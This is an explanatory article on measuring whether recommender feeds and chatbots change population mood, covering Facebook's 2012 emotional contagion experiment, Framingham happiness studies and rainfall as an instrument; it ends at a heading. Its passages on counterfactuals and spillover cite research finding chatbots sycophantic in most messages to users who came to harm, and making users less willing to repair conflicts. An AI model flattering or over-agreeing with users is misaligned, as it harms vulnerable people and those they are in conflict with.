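# Measuring whether AI systems and recommender feeds change the mood of whole populations

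## What it means for an AI system to change a population's mood

Every day, billions of people use software that chooses what they read or that talks to them. The main screen of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X is a recommender feed, a stream of posts or videos that an algorithm picks and orders for each user. ChatGPT and Gemini are chatbots, which write a new reply to each message. Companies change these products often, and a change that made every user very slightly gloomier would be hard for any one user to notice, because moods vary for many other reasons. If a company changed its feed or chatbot on a Tuesday, how would anyone, including the company, know whether millions of people felt worse by Friday?

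Comparing Monday's mood with Friday's can't show whether an AI system changed it, because people tend to cheer up as the weekend approaches, and losing a football final on Thursday could lower a whole country's mood. The problem is partly to define what "worse" means and what the mood is being compared with, and partly to measure the difference.

### How feeds and chatbots reach people

People, and increasingly machines, write the posts in a feed, and an algorithm determines which ones a user sees first. Large platforms mostly use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, share or linger. If angry posts draw more replies, this ranking shows users more angry posts, even if nobody at the company intended it. Researchers usually compare engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts the user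 follows, newest first.

A chatbot writes directly to the user, and its replies depend on what the user has just typed. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between systems that trigger emotions and systems that hold a conversation. It argues that both can do harm gradually over weeks or months, without any single post or reply looking wrong. The paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements, but if it is right, Friday may be too early to detect the harm.

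Feeds and chatbots also pose different measurement problems. With some effort, an outsider can find out what a feed shows people, because the posts exist whether or not a given user reads them. A chatbot conversation happens once, in private, and the user writes half of it. If gloomy users have gloomy conversations, either the user or the chatbot could have introduced the gloom.

Meta reported an average of 3.64 billion daily users across its apps for the third quarter of 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That total includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use mainly for private messages, so fewer people than that scroll a Meta feed on a given day. It also leaves out TikTok, YouTube and X. Among chatbots, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026), and Alphabet's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year (Rijo,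 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). These figures can't be meaningfully added or ranked, because someone who opens an app once in October counts fully in a monthly total but hardly at all in a daily average, and the same person can appear in all three.

Pillay (2026), in *We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands*, cites data from 70 countries gathered by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Two-thirds of people who regularly use AI turned to it at least once a month for emotional support or advice on sensitive personal matters. Researchers use the term "affective use" for this and other emotionally engaged use, such as seeking companionship. Affective use could still be a small part of what most of these people do with a chatbot, because the figure counts everyone who does it at least once a month.

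### Affect, and what people confuse with it

Affect means how good or bad a person feels. It includes emotions, which are short and usually about something (anger at a post), and moods, which last longer and may be about nothing in particular (an irritable week). *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) traces the term to the nineteenth-century psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who used it for the experience of pleasantness or unpleasantness. The survey extends it to stable attitudes such as liking and hating. The narrower sense, which excludes those attitudes, is more useful for describing a population's mood.

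Even in the narrow sense, a single mood score can hide changes in what people feel. Hasan and Bunescu note that some psychologists place feelings on two scales, pleasantness and activation. Rage and gloom are both unpleasant, but rage is far more activated, so a feed that made sad users angry might not change a score that measures only pleasantness. Others treat positive and negative affect as separate dimensions. In that case, a feed could give people more delight and more dread on the same day, and an overall score might not change.

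Emotional expression is the emotion visible in what a person writes, which may differ from what the person feels, as when someone posts cheerfully during a bad week. The difference matters for feeds because a change in ranking could alter expression alone. For example, users who learn that indignant posts reach more people may write more indignantly while feeling much the same as before.

Clinical distress, by contrast, means symptoms severe and lasting enough to disrupt a person's life or call for treatment, as in depression or a suicidal crisis. Veiga also reports that Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states in August 2026 over the mental health of teenagers, which is closer to clinical distress than to everyday mood. Zarinah Agnew, the neuroscientist who directs research at the Collective Intelligence Project, told Pillay that for most people the effects of AI, good or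 bad, will not reach a clinical threshold. If so, counting only diagnoses would miss most of a shift in mood. Measuring only average affect could miss clinical harm, because a chatbot could push several thousand people into crisis while barely changing the average across a billion users.

Political scientists call hostility to political opponents affective polarisation. Despite the name, it is closer to an attitude than to a mood, because it is a fairly stable dislike of a particular group. A user who spends an evening reading jokes about the other party can end it both more cheerful and more hostile. So if a feed raises hostility in an experiment, it may or may not also lower affect, and a feed that doesn't change affect may still raise hostility.

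### The comparison behind every effect

The quantity sought is a difference between two averages:

*effect = average affect with the system as deployed − average affect with the alternative*

Only the first of these is observable at any given time. The second is a counterfactual about how the same people would have felt if the system had been different or absent. Comparing the system with a different version can give a result of the opposite sign from comparing it with no system at all. Suppose, using invented figures on a scale from 0 to 10, that average affect is 6.3 under the new ranking, and would have been 6.4 under the old one and 6.1 with no feed. Tuesday's change then made people worse off by 0.1, even though the feed as a whole still leaves them 0.2 better off than having no feed. A regulator deciding whether to demand the old ranking back needs the 0.1 figure, while a parliament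 considering a ban needs the 0.2 figure.

"Absent" needs to be specified further. A teenager who leaves Instagram while her friends stay on it loses touch with them, but if the whole school leaves, the friends may find another way to meet. She may spend the hours she saves sleeping or using a rival app. Without a chatbot, a lonely man who talks to one at two in the morning might call his sister, or he might not talk to anyone.

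Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 391,000 conversations with users who had suffered bad outcomes, in which chatbots were sycophantic (flattering or too ready to agree) in over 70% of messages. That rate is worrying, but without the same count for users who came to no harm, nobody can tell how much the sycophancy contributed to the bad outcomes.

Comparing users with non-users is subject to confounding, where a third factor influences both exposure and mood. If loneliness leads people to use chatbots more, heavy users will be lonelier than light users even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness or reduce it slightly.

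Randomisation deals with this. The company gives a random half of its users the new version and leaves the other half on the old one. With enough users, the two groups will be nearly alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to record, and Thursday's football final affects both equally. Any later difference in average affect, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the change. Technology companies routinely run tests like this to see what people click on. If the company in the Tuesday example also asked both groups how they felt, it could have some answer by Friday. Outsiders can seldom assign anyone to a version of a feed, so they often have to look for a natural experiment, a change in exposure that they did not arrange but can analyse much as if they had, such as a product reaching some towns a year before others.

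Randomising individual users is vulnerable to spillover, where one person's exposure affects people who were not exposed. This could happen through emotional contagion, where one person's emotion causes a similar emotion in another. Suppose the new ranking lowers affect by 0.10 points among the users who get it, and their gloomier posts lower it by 0.04 among friends still on the old version. Comparing the two groups would show a drop of only 0.06, which understates the effect on the first group and misses the drop in the second. Assigning whole schools or towns together reduces the problem but leaves far fewer units to compare.

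Chatbots can also affect people who don't use them. Ifländer and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic AI made users more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. The other person in the conflict may feel worse without ever having used the chatbot. A survey of the chatbot's users would miss that person, even though they are part of the population being measured.

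### Small averages and large effects on a few

Studies measure mood on different scales, so researchers convert the results into standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the usual spread of scores between people. Men's heights within a country, for example, have an SD of roughly 7 centimetres, so an effect of 0.1 SD is like making every man 7 millimetres shorter. Nobody would notice that change by eye, but researchers could detect it by measuring enough men.

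Whether 0.1 SD matters depends partly on how many people it touches. Suppose affect follows a bell curve, and call the lowest 5% of scores "very low". If everyone's affect drops by 0.1 SD, about 6.1% of people now fall below the same line. In a population of a billion that is some 11 million more people feeling very low, from a shift that none of them could have pointed to. (This assumes that everybody moves by the same amount, which is rarely true.)

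An average drop in mood of 0.02 SD could mean that everyone feels 0.02 SD worse, or that 2% of users feel a full SD worse and the rest feel no different. In a population of a billion users, that 2% is 20 million people. Counting the people below the "very low" line hardly separates the two cases: the share rises from 5% to about 5.2% in the first and, if the affected users are a cross-section of everyone, to about 5.4% in the second. Gains and losses can also cancel, so a system that is good for some people and bad for others can have an average effect of zero.

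Agnew expects a similar pattern with chatbots. Agnew told Pillay that early research on AI in education found that it helps creative thinkers learn and can hinder people who lack those skills, and that emotional skills may work the same way. Data on affect would have to confirm this analogy. Testing it would mean deciding in advance which groups are likely to be affected most, such as heavy users or people with a history of depression, and including enough people from each group to measure it separately. Researchers can't observe the effect on a single individual, because they can't see how that person would have felt otherwise.

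### Where data on affect come from

The most direct way to learn how people feel is to ask them. A researcher can send a questionnaire, or a platform can run an in-feed survey, which places a short question about current feelings among the posts. The main weakness is that the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and the change under study can affect who answers. If a new ranking causes the unhappiest users to leave the app, a later in-feed survey reaches only those who stayed, and the average reported mood may well rise.

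The question a survey asks also matters. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which more people said that chatbots hurt than said that they help those who turn to them for social and mental health support. This is good evidence about public opinion but hardly any about mood, because respondents were judging what chatbots do to people who use them this way, and many may never have done so themselves.

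Behaviour and health records don't depend on people reporting how they feel. Platforms log how long people stay and when they delete their accounts, and health systems record prescriptions, emergency visits and deaths. But these records are only indirect evidence of affect. A user may stay for an hour because she is enjoying herself or because she can't stop. Health records include serious outcomes that a mood questionnaire could miss, but they mostly cover people who seek care, and the counts also shift when a clinic opens or doctors change how they diagnose.

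Posts are plentiful and easy to collect, and they go back years. Researchers can score the emotional words in many people's posts and combine the scores into a daily or weekly mood index without surveying anyone. But the index measures only the emotions people express, and it covers only people who write. The scoring is also crude. Ifländer and colleagues object that the standard emotion categories fold frustration into anger, and that psychologists dispute whether people everywhere express emotions in the same way. Feeds are harder still to study this way because the ranking under study also influences what users choose to post. Facebook's researchers still relied on text when they altered the News Feed in 2012 and looked for the effect in users' later posts.

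## Facebook's 2012 News Feed experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts in several hundred thousand users' feeds, without telling them, and checked whether the users' own posts became gloomier or more cheerful. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, published the results with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University during the study. They concluded in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) that emotions spread through Facebook even when friends neither meet nor address each other.

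Facebook assigned users to conditions at random, so the study avoids the confounding that affects comparisons of heavy and light users. Its weakness is the outcome measure, because nobody asked users how they felt.

### How Facebook altered the feeds

The News Feed already left out much of what a user's friends posted, because friends often write more than one person can read. From 11 to 18 January, Facebook ran two experiments in parallel on 689,003 people who used the site in English. One reduced the positive posts that people saw, and the other reduced the negative posts. Each time a user in the first experiment opened the feed, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. A dropped post could reappear the next time the user opened the feed, and it stayed on the friend's own page.

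The software sorted posts with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts how many words in a text belong to categories such as positive emotion. In *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2007*, Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues list 406 words and word stems for positive emotion ("love", "nice") and 499 for negative emotion ("hurt", "nasty"). A stem matches any word that begins with it, so "hungr" matches both "hungry" and "hungriest". In the Facebook experiment, a post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from the positive list and negative if it contained at least one from the negative list, so a post could be both.

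Each experiment needed its own control group because the two removed different shares of the feed. By this rule, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative, so removing 10% of the positive posts cut the feed by 4.68%, while removing 10% of the negative posts cut it by 2.24%. At 90%, the cuts were about 42% and 20%. Seeing fewer posts might itself change what people write, whatever the posts contained, so Facebook removed a matching share of posts at random from each control group's feeds.

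About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one status update that week. For each person, Kramer and colleagues computed the percentages of words that LIWC counted as positive and as negative. The groups had not differed detectably in the week before. The comparison gave more weight to users whose feeds lost more posts.

### What changed in the users' own posts

In the table, *d* (Cohen's d) is the difference, in standard deviations, between the experimental group and its control. The last column is a check on the printed values.

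| Posts reduced in the feed | Words in users' own updates | Change (percentage points) | t | d as printed | d recomputed from t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 | −5.63 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 2.71 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −5.51 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 2.19 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

All four changes are in the direction that emotional contagion predicts, but they are very small. The largest is a drop of about one positive word per thousand, as Kramer described it in a Facebook post quoted in Pew Research Center's *Facebook's experiment causes a lot of fuss for little result* (2014). The data contain 122 million words, or just under 200 per person for the week, so the effect is roughly one fewer positive word for every five people.

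People also wrote less. Users who saw fewer positive posts produced 96.7% as many words as their controls, and users who saw fewer negative posts produced 99.7% as many. This is why the main results are percentages of words and not raw counts. The 3.3% drop in the first group is six or seven words per person over the week, while positive language changed by only a fifth of a word. The drop is hard to interpret, because a blander feed may have given people less to respond to, or some people may have felt low and stopped posting. If some did stop posting because they felt low, the word percentages would understate the effect, since those people left no words to score. The printed degrees of freedom imply that 620,589 people entered the main analysis, about a tenth fewer than the 689,003 in the experiment.

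Two of the printed statistics can't be right. One is the effect size *d* for the rise in negative words, printed as 0.001. When two groups are of equal size, *d* is approximately 2*t*/√*N*, where *N* is the total number of people in both groups. Here *N* is about 310,000 and √*N* about 557, so the formula gives 0.0097, about ten times the printed value. For the fall in positive words it gives 2 × 5.63 / 557 = 0.020, which matches the paper. The formula is only approximate for a weighted comparison, but it also reproduces both values from the other experiment.

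The implied standard deviation also points to the mistake. Since *d* is the change divided by the standard deviation, a change of 0.04 points and a *d* of 0.001 would mean that people's percentages of negative words had a standard deviation of 40 points. The other experiment implies 3.5 points for the same measure. The decimal point in 0.001 is almost certainly one place too far to the left, and *d* should be 0.01.

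The other error is in the *P* value for the rise in positive words. The paper gives *P* < 0.003 for *t* = 2.19, but in a sample this large that *t* gives a two-sided *P* of about 0.03. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that big about three times in a hundred, so the result is weak evidence in a study that tests four differences. The journal's July 2014 correction dealt only with the authors' affiliations.

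The reported drops in how much people wrote are also odd. The 3.3% drop has a *z* of −4.78 and the 0.3% drop has a *z* of −7.219. Because the groups were about the same size, the *z* for the larger drop should have been much further from zero. These oddities don't overturn the two main results, whose *t* values are above 5. But the two cross-emotion results, where reducing one emotion raised the other, are statistically the weakest of the four, and Kramer and colleagues relied on them to argue that feelings had changed.

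### From words to feelings

Yarkoni (2014), in *In defense of Facebook*, gives an example of how what people write could change without their feelings changing. Someone logs on to write about a wonderful day at the beach and sees that an acquaintance's father has just died. She decides not to post because it would be tactless to celebrate, though she may not feel any sadder. Yarkoni points out that the effects were so small that a few such decisions could account for them. People might also reuse words they have just read, or match their friends' tone because they feel they ought to.

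Kramer and colleagues accepted that mimicry might explain part of the result. They argued that it couldn't explain all of it, because people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words, and they couldn't have been mimicking posts they didn't see. Galen Panger, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, showed in a 2016 article that removing posts of one kind raises the share of the other kind, so these people could still have been mimicking the positive posts.

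Take 100 posts that a feed would otherwise show, of which 47 are positive, 22 negative and 31 neutral, and drop half of the positive ones. About 77 posts remain, still with 22 negative ones among them. The matching control user also has 77 posts left, but because Facebook removed posts at random, only about 17 of them are negative. The first user sees some 30% more negative posts than the second, so copying alone could make that user's posts more negative. (This assumes that no post was both positive and negative. When Panger asked Kramer how many were, Kramer didn't know.)

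Kramer and colleagues also argued that if users were reacting to the news in their friends' posts rather than the emotion, bad news should have had the stronger effect. They found no difference between the sizes of the positive and negative effects (*P* = 0.72). But people who merely copied their friends' words would also copy positive and negative words about equally, so this test doesn't distinguish feeling from copying either.

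Several studies had suggested that friends' happy posts make people feel worse about their own lives, and Kramer and colleagues presented their results as evidence against this. In *Emotion in Social Media*, Panger (2017) quotes Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, citing the company's research to make the same reassuring point. But users who envy a friend's holiday are unlikely to say so. Panger cites work by Krasnova and colleagues in which envious users responded with flattering posts about themselves. LIWC would score those posts as cheerful, so envy could have looked like shared happiness in the experiment's results.

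Word counting has its own errors. In *Choosing the Right Words*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) had three judges decide whether the word in each of 1,000 LIWC matches in Facebook posts contributed the emotion LIWC assigned to it. The judges, who were lenient enough to count "Happy New Year" as positive emotion, accepted 67.9% of the positive matches and 72.8% of the negative ones. Of 100 errors the team sorted by cause, more than half came from words used in another sense or as another part of speech, such as "play" in an invitation to the theatre. Another 16 were simple negations, such as "don't be afraid to fail", which LIWC counts as negative. A few came from word stems, as when LIWC counted "thank you for his number" as negative because the stem for "numb" also matches "number".

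Errors like these are more likely to hide an effect than to create one. If people in both groups write "number" equally often, the difference between the groups remains but is harder to detect because of the added noise. The errors also weakened the treatment, because Facebook hid theatre invitations along with happy posts. Word counting would produce a false effect only if the altered feed changed how often the errors occurred. This could happen if users who read about more accidents wrote "hope nobody got hurt" more often, since that phrase contains a word from each list and reveals little about the user's own mood.

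LIWC scores are even less reliable for short posts. Pennebaker and colleagues checked LIWC against judges' ratings of essays by 72 students and found correlations of 0.41 for positive emotion and 0.31 for negative emotion. The median Facebook post in Panger's sample had eight words, so one matching word would raise its score from zero to 12.5%.

Panger also tested whether the scores track what people feel. Facebook users reported their emotions several times a day for a week, and Panger compared these reports with their recent posts. The users' own ratings of their posts had a low to moderate correlation with their daily feelings. LIWC scores of the same posts had a correlation of only 0.09 with how positive or negative people felt, which was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 344 users. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social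 Networks Provide a Window Into…*, found a similar result in four studies of young adults. Counts of emotion words neither predicted people's feelings nor were predicted by them, but human judges who read the posts could predict how the writers felt. This suggests that posts contain some information about people's feelings and that LIWC misses most of it.

The weak link between people's words and their feelings is also a problem for anyone who finds the experiment reassuring. Yarkoni treats a *d* of 0.02 as negligible, but that is the shift in words. If Panger's 0.09 were the true strength of the link, and the feed changed people's words only by changing their feelings, a shift of 0.02 SD in words would imply a shift of 0.02 / 0.09, or about 0.2 SD, in feelings. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the true shift in feelings may well be zero, but the experiment can't distinguish between a shift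 of zero and one of 0.2 SD.

No platform seems to have published a direct replication, and outside researchers have used different methods. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) studied a random sample of Twitter users for a week without altering their feeds, and compared the emotions in those feeds with a statistical baseline. It found signs of contagion, with some users much more susceptible than others. *Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent* (Takahashi and Tsugawa, 2026) avoided word counting by using a platform where people label the emotion of each post themselves. Posts with a given label tended to follow feeds rich in the same emotion, but happy and affectionate posts were also unusually common before angry ones, which would not be expected from simple contagion. Neither study assigned anyone to a feed,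 so friends who share tastes or live through the same events could produce much of the pattern. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rainfall as a substitute for random assignment, though it also measured emotion by scoring posts.

Experiments in which people report how they feel are closer to what a regulator would want. *Gratitude and Social Media*, a pilot experiment, found that people exposed to grateful exchanges on Facebook did not feel more grateful but did report higher satisfaction with life. The paper also cites a study in which strangers' positive Instagram posts lowered positive affect among people prone to comparing themselves with others and raised it among people who weren't. If Facebook users react in both ways, opposite effects may have largely cancelled out in the 2012 averages. Later feed experiments, including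 *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), have put questions about anger and sadness in the feed itself.

### Tiny effects at Facebook's scale

Kramer and colleagues argued at the end of their paper that an effect of *d* = 0.001 is not negligible at Facebook's scale, because in early 2013 it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. They don't show the calculation, but if they used the misprinted 0.001, the corrected effect would correspond to ten times as many expressions.

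Yarkoni compared the largest effect to making American men about a twentieth of an inch taller on average. That comparison is fair for any one user, but it doesn't show whether the effect matters for a population. On the bell curve used earlier, lowering everyone's affect by 0.001 SD adds about 100,000 people with "very low" affect per billion. A drop of 0.01 SD adds about a million, and a drop of 0.02 SD adds about two million, which would give a regulator reason to care.

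These are numbers of people feeling worse, but the experiment counted the words people wrote. Half a million extra negative words a day could come from people whose mood hasn't changed. A large number of users also multiplies any benefits, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. The argument gives a good reason to look for small effects on mood, but it doesn't show that Facebook had found one.

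It's also unclear how a real change in ranking would compare with the experiment. Kramer and colleagues called their manipulation minimal, while Yarkoni described it as removing a substantial proportion of the emotional content. Yarkoni's description seems more accurate for a user who lost 90% of positive posts on each viewing. But the experiment lasted a week, and a new ranking may stay in place for years.

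The experiment also did not measure what happens when everyone's feed changes together. At the time of the controversy, Yarkoni put Facebook's membership at over half a billion, so the participants were at most about 0.14% of users, and someone with 200 friends would typically have had none in the study. This helped the comparison by keeping spillover between the groups low. But if Facebook had made every feed gloomier, each user's gloomier posts would have reached friends whose feeds were already gloomier, and the effect might have grown. *Complex Contagions* (2017), a review of research on how behaviour spreads, calls the results suggestive because the study could not eliminate the mutual influence between users in the same network.

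### The dispute over consent

The paper claimed consent only on the grounds that every user had accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy when opening an account. After the paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014, many users and researchers objected that accepting a website's terms is not agreeing to take part in an experiment. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes a second main objection, that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler note in *Unexpected expectations* that the strength of the reaction surprised the people involved.

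Universities in the United States normally send research on people to an institutional review board, which applies a federal policy known as the Common Rule. Cornell's board decided that this project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who handled the paper for the journal, told *The Atlantic* that the authors' letter had described Cornell's approval as covering a "pre-existing dataset", according to Retraction Watch, a site that follows problems in published research. Readers of the site noticed that the paper credits all three authors, including the two from Cornell, with designing the research. If they helped design it before Facebook collected the data, the dataset wasn't pre-existing in the ordinary sense. Cornell's decision may have followed its rules, but it meant that no university reviewed the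 risks to users, even though Cornell researchers had helped design the study.

In July, the journal published an expression of concern but did not retract the paper. The journal's policy requires adherence to the Common Rule, but editor-in-chief Verma wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the rule, and that the rule did not bar the researchers from using the data. Verma still called it a matter of concern that the data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

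Yarkoni gave the fullest defence of the company. He argued that Facebook had added nothing to anyone's feed, and that it arranges and constantly adjusts every feed anyway. He also argued that large web companies run huge numbers of experiments on their users, mostly to raise revenue, so it made little sense to attack one of the few with a scientific purpose. When a critic commenting on his post asked about a user who was contemplating suicide, Yarkoni answered that ethics rules define risk relative to ordinary life, where people see upsetting news on Facebook every day, and that he would have approved the study without hesitation.

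This is a reasonable argument that the average user faced little risk. It is weaker for unusual users, because the study did not measure distress and could not have detected harm to a few hundred people. Companies run many such tests without asking users, but that is as much a reason to review the other tests as to leave this one alone. Kramer apologised for how the paper had described the research and for the anxiety it caused.

 

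Yarkoni also predicted that Facebook would respond to the backlash by continuing to experiment but no longer publishing the results. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* records a similar warning from some ethicists that severe attacks could discourage research. Yarkoni's prediction is hard to test because outsiders can't tell whether a company kept an experiment secret or never ran it. The effect on outside researchers is easier to see. Ferrara and Yang cited the ethical concerns about manipulating content at this scale to explain why they observed Twitter users instead of experimenting on them.

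Other researchers have found ways to run experiments without the platforms' cooperation. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes browser extensions that reorder the posts in a volunteer's own feed, and presents a method for placing controlled content inside Reddit's interface. The paper also reports a test, with 219 participants, of whether the altered pages looked authentic. Volunteers can consent and answer questions about their feelings, which Facebook's users had no chance to do, but it would be hard to recruit as many volunteers as the 689,003 users in Facebook's experiment.

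## Using rainfall to trace mood between Facebook friends

Friends tend to be happy or unhappy at the same time. One friend's good mood may cheer the other up. Cheerful people may also seek each other out, which sociologists call homophily, or the same event may affect both friends, such as a factory closing in their town. Anyone measuring how a feed changes a population's mood has to separate these explanations, because a change to one user's feed affects other users' moods only if moods pass between friends.

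### Happiness in Framingham

The best-known claim that happiness spreads comes from Fowler and Christakis (2008), in *Dynamic spread of happiness in a large social network*. They studied 4,739 people in the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. Staff had asked participants to name their relatives and a close friend so that the study could trace them for the next examination, and Fowler and Christakis used these records to map who knew whom. Unlike the Facebook experiment, the Framingham study measured mood by asking people. At three examinations, around 1986, 1996 and 2000, participants reported how often in the past week they had felt happy, enjoyed life, felt hopeful and felt as good as other people. Fowler and Christakis classified participants as happy if they had a perfect score on all four questions, and about 60% did.

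Participants were 15.3% more likely to be happy if someone directly connected to them was happy, 9.8% more likely if a friend's friend was, and 5.6% more likely if someone three steps away was. Fowler and Christakis then built a model that accounted for both people's happiness at the previous examination. In that model, a friend who lived within a mile and became happy raised a person's chance of being happy by 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 57%. Friends who lived further away had no detectable effect, and neither did co-workers.

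Their main argument for contagion relied on one-sided friendships, in which a participant named a friend who did not name them back. A shared event such as a factory closure would affect both people regardless of who named whom, but people probably take their emotional cues from those they regard as friends. When two nearby people had named each other and one became happy, the other's chance of being happy rose by 63% (12% to 148%). When only the newly happy person had named the other, it rose by 12% (−13% to 47%). Contagion would produce this pattern, but the intervals overlap a lot. If the two estimates are roughly independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight.

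### Height, acne and hidden likeness

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, applied similar methods to traits that friends are unlikely to pass on. Among 4,300 to 5,400 American adolescents, having a friend with acne was associated with 62% higher odds of acne, and having a friend with headaches was associated with 47% higher odds of headaches. Each extra inch of a friend's height was associated with about a fifth of an inch of one's own. All three results shrank and lost significance after Cohen-Cole and Fletcher adjusted for the friends' shared environment. They called the unadjusted effects significant, but the printed intervals for acne and headaches include no effect, so only the height result is significant by the usual standard. Teenagers do not grow because their friends do, so the height result alone shows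 that these methods can find a social effect where there is none.

A shared environment can be measured in part, but hidden similarity between friends is harder to deal with. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that no amount of data on moods and friendships alone can separate its effects from contagion. Your friend's past mood is evidence of their temperament, and because similar people become friends, their temperament is evidence of yours. Your temperament, in turn, helps predict your mood today. Your friend's past mood therefore predicts your present mood even if neither of you has ever influenced the other.

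Friends' moods can be correlated simply because similar people become friends. In an invented town, half the people are cheerful by temperament and happy in 80% of weeks, while the other half are happy in 40%. Three-quarters of friendships join people of the same temperament, and nobody influences anybody. A person then has a 63.3% chance of being happy in a week when their friend is happy and a 55% chance when their friend is unhappy. The first chance is 15% higher than the second, almost exactly the gap in Framingham. The gap is about 7% for a friend's friend and 4% at three steps, so similarity alone also produces an association that fades with distance, though a little faster than the one in Framingham. Fowler and Christakis's adjustment for earlier happiness would remove some of this effect, but one week's answers from several years ago are a poor measure of temperament.

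The argument from who named whom can also fail. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which people with similar hidden traits were more likely to become friends and nobody influenced anyone. Friends' past behaviour still predicted people's own behaviour, and the strength of the prediction differed between the two directions of a one-sided friendship. This can happen when the people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them, and the hidden trait affects some people's behaviour more strongly than others'. Shalizi and Thomas thought researchers could avoid the problem by measuring every trait that affects either the friendships or the behaviour, but they were not sure that even the 46 characteristics accounted for in a study of instant messaging were enough.

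Christakis and Fowler answered their critics in *Social Contagion Theory* (2011). They set out the assumptions behind their methods and pointed to other datasets, some of them experimental, with different strengths and weaknesses. They also cited the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who had calculated how strong a hidden factor would need to be to account for their findings. VanderWeele judged the results for happiness less robust than those for obesity and smoking. The reply is therefore a fair defence of studying contagion with imperfect data, but it supports the claim about happiness less strongly than the others.

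Later work weakened that claim further. The Framingham participants made up nearly a quarter of the town, and more than 1,500 extended families had several members in the study. Lee and Ogburn (2019), in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, pointed out that standard methods treat such people as independent. This makes confidence intervals too narrow and can produce an association between unrelated things that both cluster among the same families and friends. They reanalyzed several Framingham papers on peer influence and found signs of the problem. An interval that starts at 1% would need to widen only slightly to include zero.

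### Rain as a substitute for an experiment

To separate contagion from similarity between friends, researchers need something that changes one friend's mood, has nothing to do with why the two became friends and cannot affect the other friend directly. Fowler and Christakis, working with Coviello and colleagues, used rain. Rain in Seattle may make residents gloomier, but it doesn't fall on their friends in Phoenix, and nobody's mood causes it. If the friends in Phoenix write gloomier posts on days when it rains in Seattle but not in Phoenix, similar temperaments can't be the reason, because temperament doesn't change with the day's weather.

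Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument. *A Practical Introduction to Regression-based Causal Inference in Meteorology (II)* (2025) lists three conditions that it must meet:

- Relevance: rain must change what the people it falls on write.
- Independence: rain must be unrelated to the hidden factors that make friends alike.
- Exclusion: rain must affect the distant friends only by changing what the people in the rain express.

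If all three hold, the effect is a simple ratio:

*contagion = change in the dry city's posts when it rains on friends ÷ change in those friends' own posts*

Coviello and colleagues estimated this in two stages. They worked with city averages, because computing the influence of billions of friendships over thousands of days would have been too expensive, and because everyone in a city gets much the same weather. With the adjustments for local rain left out, the first stage predicts what the friends write:

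*friends' expression = day + city + b × friends' rain + noise*

The "day" term absorbs whatever affects the whole country, such as Christmas, and the "city" term absorbs lasting differences between places. The number *b* is the effect of rain on what people post. The second stage uses the prediction in place of the friends' actual posts:

*own city's expression = day + city + γ × predicted friends' expression + noise*

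The goal is to estimate γ (gamma), the strength of contagion. Using the prediction matters because the mood of friends' actual posts moves with that of a person's own for all the reasons that complicated the Framingham study. If a band popular in both Phoenix and Seattle split up, fans' actual posts in both cities would become sadder, but the prediction wouldn't change because it depends only on rain.

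In an invented example, 20.00% of posts by Phoenix residents' out-of-town friends contain a negative word when it is dry everywhere. When it rains on all of those friends, the share rises to 20.20%, so *b* is 0.20 percentage points. On the same days, Phoenix stays dry, but the share of its residents' posts with a negative word rises from 19.00% to 19.10%, or by 0.10 points. Dividing 0.10 by 0.20 gives a γ of 0.5, so Phoenix residents shift half as much as their friends do.

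γ is also the total effect of one person on all their friends. Suppose everyone has 100 friends. If one person writes an extra negative post, the average across each friend's own 100 friends rises by a hundredth of a post, so each friend writes γ/100 extra posts. The 100 friends together write γ extra posts.

### What the rain changed

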